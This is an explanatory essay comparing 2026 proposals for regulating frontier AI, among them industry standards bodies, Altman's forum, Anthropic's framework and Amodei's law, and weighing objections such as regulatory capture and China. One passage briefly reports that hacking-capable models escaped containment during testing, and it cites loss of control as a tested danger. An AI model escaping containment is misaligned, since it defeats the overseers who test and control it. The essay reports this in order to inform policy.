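In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a fuller version of the idea he had put to the G7 leaders at Évian. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants independent members to hold a majority on the proposed body's board.

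The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so companies couldn't train their models on the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

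FINRA is a private body, but American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels can no longer do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that no other federal agency has clear legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body. AI developers have no duty to join any such body, so Hassabis's second stage would probably need a new law.

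In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest developers were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

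*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The proposed authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said publicly how it would enforce them. Without a law behind the authority, a company that disliked a test result could leave.

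OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the forum would certify both countries and companies, which would have to comply to get access to frontier models and markets. This resembles the money-laundering task force more than FINRA, because whole countries would lose access if they failed to comply. It would work best on a country like Arvonia, whose hospitals want American models, and worst on China, which has its own models.

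OpenAI asks for less in its domestic policy plan, published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the plan's evaluator cannot block a release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to have that power. He wrote in an essay on 10 June that the release of models that don't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the US government took two of his company's models off the market, though without the tests and procedures he had in mind.

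The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the detailed plan that accompanied the essay, is more cautious. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and publish a review of the company's risk report.

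Anthropic offers the power to block as one of several options. Under one version, an agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, block its further deployments until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under another option, the agency would have to go to court first. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but restricting the agency to listed failures might leave it unable to act on an unlisted danger.

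On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposal in more detail. Government agencies or licensed testers would have to test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company through "a well-defined administrative process". Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each developer. The law would also require risk assessments from the start of training and limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI.

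Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily. It now works with embedded evaluators, waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better models, and has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei still argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put the public at risk.

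### What researchers and other outsiders propose

The Brookings commentary says the companies' offer of a standards body is acceptable only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It also calls for the standards to cover competition, such as whether smaller firms can get computing power. That would give more people a reason to support the body, but its members would have more to argue about before they reached the question of which models to hold back.

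*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) adapts the financial model most closely. It proposes an international organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. If a country had a frontier developer but no rules on testing, the organisation would refuse to certify it, and certified countries would stop buying products that depend on its AI and stop selling it specialised chips. The country's government would then have a reason to regulate its developer, but it would still decide for itself whether to stop a release.

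In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower task. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (The News International, 2026), it would set standards for containing models that are good at hacking and keep a registry of serious incidents. This fits the summer's accidents better than a release test would, because the models escaped during testing. Yann LeCun, another well-known AI researcher, did not sign and attributes the incidents to engineering failures, but better containment standards would be useful even if he is right.

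| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What would bind China and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, failing models stay out of the US market | Access to the US market; open models could be covered |
| The companies' own body | Probably the body | Not settled | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing announced |
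| Altman's forum | Probably the forum | Not settled | No direct veto described; the forum could withhold certification | Access to US models and markets |
| Anthropic, June | The law, with yearly review by an agency | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, under some options | US law only; small open-weight developers fall outside |
| Amodei, November | Not settled | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government | Controls on chips and data centres for China |
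| Brookings | Companies, governments and civil society | Not settled | Not settled; probably national regulators | Not settled |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation | National regulators | National regulators | Trade limits on uncertified countries |

China is the weakest point in most of these plans. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, except to sell in the United States. A Chinese developer with few American customers could ignore the requirement.

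Amodei would mainly slow China down, by blocking its access to chips and foreign data centres and by stopping its developers from training on the outputs of American models. His September essay also proposed a deal. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises its terms: both countries would test models before release, ban uses such as designing biological weapons, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. The two approaches conflict, though export controls also give Washington something to offer in negotiations. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other about a model, but it wouldn't require anyone to withhold the model from release.

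AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement. The history of bank capital standards supports this order. The United States and Britain settled their own rules first, which gave the rest of the committee a concrete text to respond to.

### Regulatory capture and the other objections

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic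 was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and rules that keep every company in its current position benefit the leader.

The companies' main reply is that small firms would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and Anthropic would exempt any developer below its proposed spending and revenue limits. Anthropic also suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Amodei argues that states should stay free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports these passages.

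The charge of regulatory capture is much stronger against the companies' own standards body than against Amodei's proposed law. The companies are designing the body themselves, and no public authority would oversee it. Amodei's law would let a regulator block a company's models, and it would leave stricter state laws and the company's liability in place. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for those terms, though it could still gain from details such as which tests count.

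David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that regulation would slow AI development. He called a new agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) responded in August that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

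Sacks is right that queues are a risk, since even the EU's AI Office is short of safety staff. A fixed limit such as Hassabis's 30 days would shorten them, but the law would also have to settle whether a model can go on sale if the testers haven't finished by then. Allowing the sale would weaken a slow agency, while blocking it would make the developer bear the agency's delays. The handicap against China looks like a smaller problem, because 30 days is a modest part of the lead that closed American models have had over open-weight ones, which Epoch AI estimated at six months to a year.

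Rules on training are harder to enforce, because a developer can train a model in secret. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips in large data centres occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare these fingerprints with a log of training runs supplied by the developer. They would also track chip sales, so that a company couldn't hide a second data centre. The method needs changes to chips and the cooperation of the countries that host them, so it could not yet support an agreement with China. Embedded evaluators could do some of the same work sooner, but only at companies that let them in. Tests before release need fewer of these checks, as long as the tester gets the same model as the public.

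None of the proposals solves the problem of recalling open-weight models. Hassabis's proposal would allow testing of open models from any country, which could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous one. If a foreign developer publishes the weights anyway, a ban on sales in the United States might keep the model out of American businesses and cloud services, but people could still download it. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, Amodei has rejected a ban on open models and called for testing instead.

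In its June plan, Anthropic proposes a partial remedy for models that controls fail to stop. It asks governments to invest in defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the dangerous capability comes from. Disease surveillance and stockpiles would help as much against an attacker using a downloaded Chinese model as against one using Claude. But Anthropic warns that these defences take years to build, while open-weight developers need only months to catch up.
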